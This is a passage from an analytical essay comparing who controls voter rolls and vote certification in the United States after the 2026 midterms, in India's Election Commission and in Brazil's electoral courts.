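The administration also tried to influence certification before voting ended. On October 22 it asked a judge to delay certification of Alaska's Senate race if the Republican incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan, lost and another candidate named Sullivan had taken enough votes to cast doubt on the margin. Young (2026), in *J6*, an opinion newsletter, quotes Trump as saying "I'm the one who said do it." The administration needed a court because no federal official could withhold the certificate.

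Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. On November 4, Trump said he would accept the results (News From The States, *Trump accepts the blue tsunami, despite months of election legal battles, threats*, 2026). His officials still plan to pursue the issue of noncitizen voting in 2027 (Nissenbaum, *Trump and his allies lost on Election Day*, 2026). Election officials expect more pressure, though the court rulings will make it harder to apply (Joffe-Block, *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*, 2026).

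The midterms are good evidence that a president could not use a federal list to change the count when state officials refused and judges supported them. *Here's What 34 Courts Have Said About the Trump Administration's Attempts* (Steele, 2026), a Brennan Center review from October, found that courts had overwhelmingly ruled against the administration. But the midterms did not test what would happen if control of the government depended on a few thousand disputed ballots in one state, particularly one whose officials wanted to use the list.

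### India's commission and its borrowed staff

In India, a national body does the work that states do in the United States. The Election Commission of India runs elections to the national parliament and the state assemblies, for an electorate of about 970 million people in 2024. It has only a few hundred permanent staff at its headquarters, but the constitution requires the national and state governments to lend it the people it needs. Some 15 million polling and security staff worked on the 2024 election. Local officials, many of them schoolteachers, keep the roll for each polling station.

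The law places these employees under the commission's control and discipline while they do election work. No American president has such authority over county clerks, but the Indian employees still work for their state governments. In August 2025 the commission told West Bengal, then governed by an opponent of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, to suspend four officials accused of adding false names to the roll. The chief minister at first refused, but the state suspended them about two weeks later, after the commission had summoned the state's top civil servant to Delhi.

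In June 2025 India's election commission began rebuilding the voter roll, starting in the state of Bihar. Its draft roll there left out about 6.5 million of 79 million names. The commission said these people had died, moved or registered twice, or could not be found. Critics said it was also removing eligible voters who lacked the right papers. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the missing names with reasons.

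The commission extended the revision to twelve more states and territories that November. It reportedly used software to compare current voters with rolls from the early 2000s. The software flagged "logical discrepancies", such as a parent's name that did not match or a parent less than 15 years older than the child. In West Bengal it flagged more than 12 million people. Some mismatches were probably harmless, since Bengali names often have several English spellings.

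The software mattered much more in West Bengal than in Nevada because the commission using it controlled the roll and had legal authority to act on what it found. Nevada could ignore a federal list, but a flagged voter in West Bengal had to satisfy officials working for the commission. The commission still needed people to hear the cases, and when it and the state government could not agree on who should do this, the Supreme Court brought in judges in February 2026.

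People disagree about whether this central power belongs to the executive. The chief election commissioner has the same protection from dismissal as a Supreme Court judge. But a 2023 law gives the prime minister and a minister he chooses two of the three seats on the committee that selects the commissioners. The leader of the opposition holds the third. The government can therefore choose the people who run the elections it contests, even if it cannot easily remove them afterwards.

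### Brazil's electoral courts

Brazil's electoral courts register voters, run the polls, count the votes, certify the winners and settle disputes. The Superior Electoral Court in Brasília has seven members. Three come from the Supreme Federal Court and two from the next highest court. The president appoints two lawyers to the other seats from names the Supreme Federal Court puts forward.

Since 2000 all Brazilian voters have used electronic machines, which are not connected to the internet. When voting ends, each machine prints its totals, and poll workers post a copy at the polling place. They also remove a memory device, and its contents are sent to the court over the court's own network. Computers in Brasília have added up the totals since 2020, when a technical fault delayed the results by a few hours. In the 2022 presidential runoff, the winner was clear within about three hours of the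 polls closing.

Anyone can compare a printed slip with the figure the court publishes for that machine, so local people can check how the votes were added up centrally. The machine keeps no paper record of each vote, so they cannot check its tally with a recount. President Jair Bolsonaro wanted printed votes, but Congress rejected the idea in 2021.

Central counting did not help Bolsonaro stay in power. He spent much of his term attacking the voting machines, then lost in 2022 by 1.8 percentage points. The electoral court declared his opponent, Lula, the winner on election night. Bolsonaro's party asked the court to throw out the votes from about 280,000 older machines, but the court refused and fined the party and its allies nearly 23 million reais. In 2023 the court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 for his attacks on the voting system.

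Bolsonaro's government had more influence over voters' access to the polls than over the vote count. On the day of the runoff, the federal highway police stopped hundreds of buses, many of them in the northeast, where Lula was strongest. The head of the electoral court ordered the police to end the stops.

In Brazil, then, central software strengthened an independent court, but the arrangement depends on the court staying independent. Critics already object that the same judges write the election rules, run the elections and rule on complaints about them. A Brazilian president who gained control of the court would control every step from registration to certification, while an American president would still have to deal with thousands of local offices.
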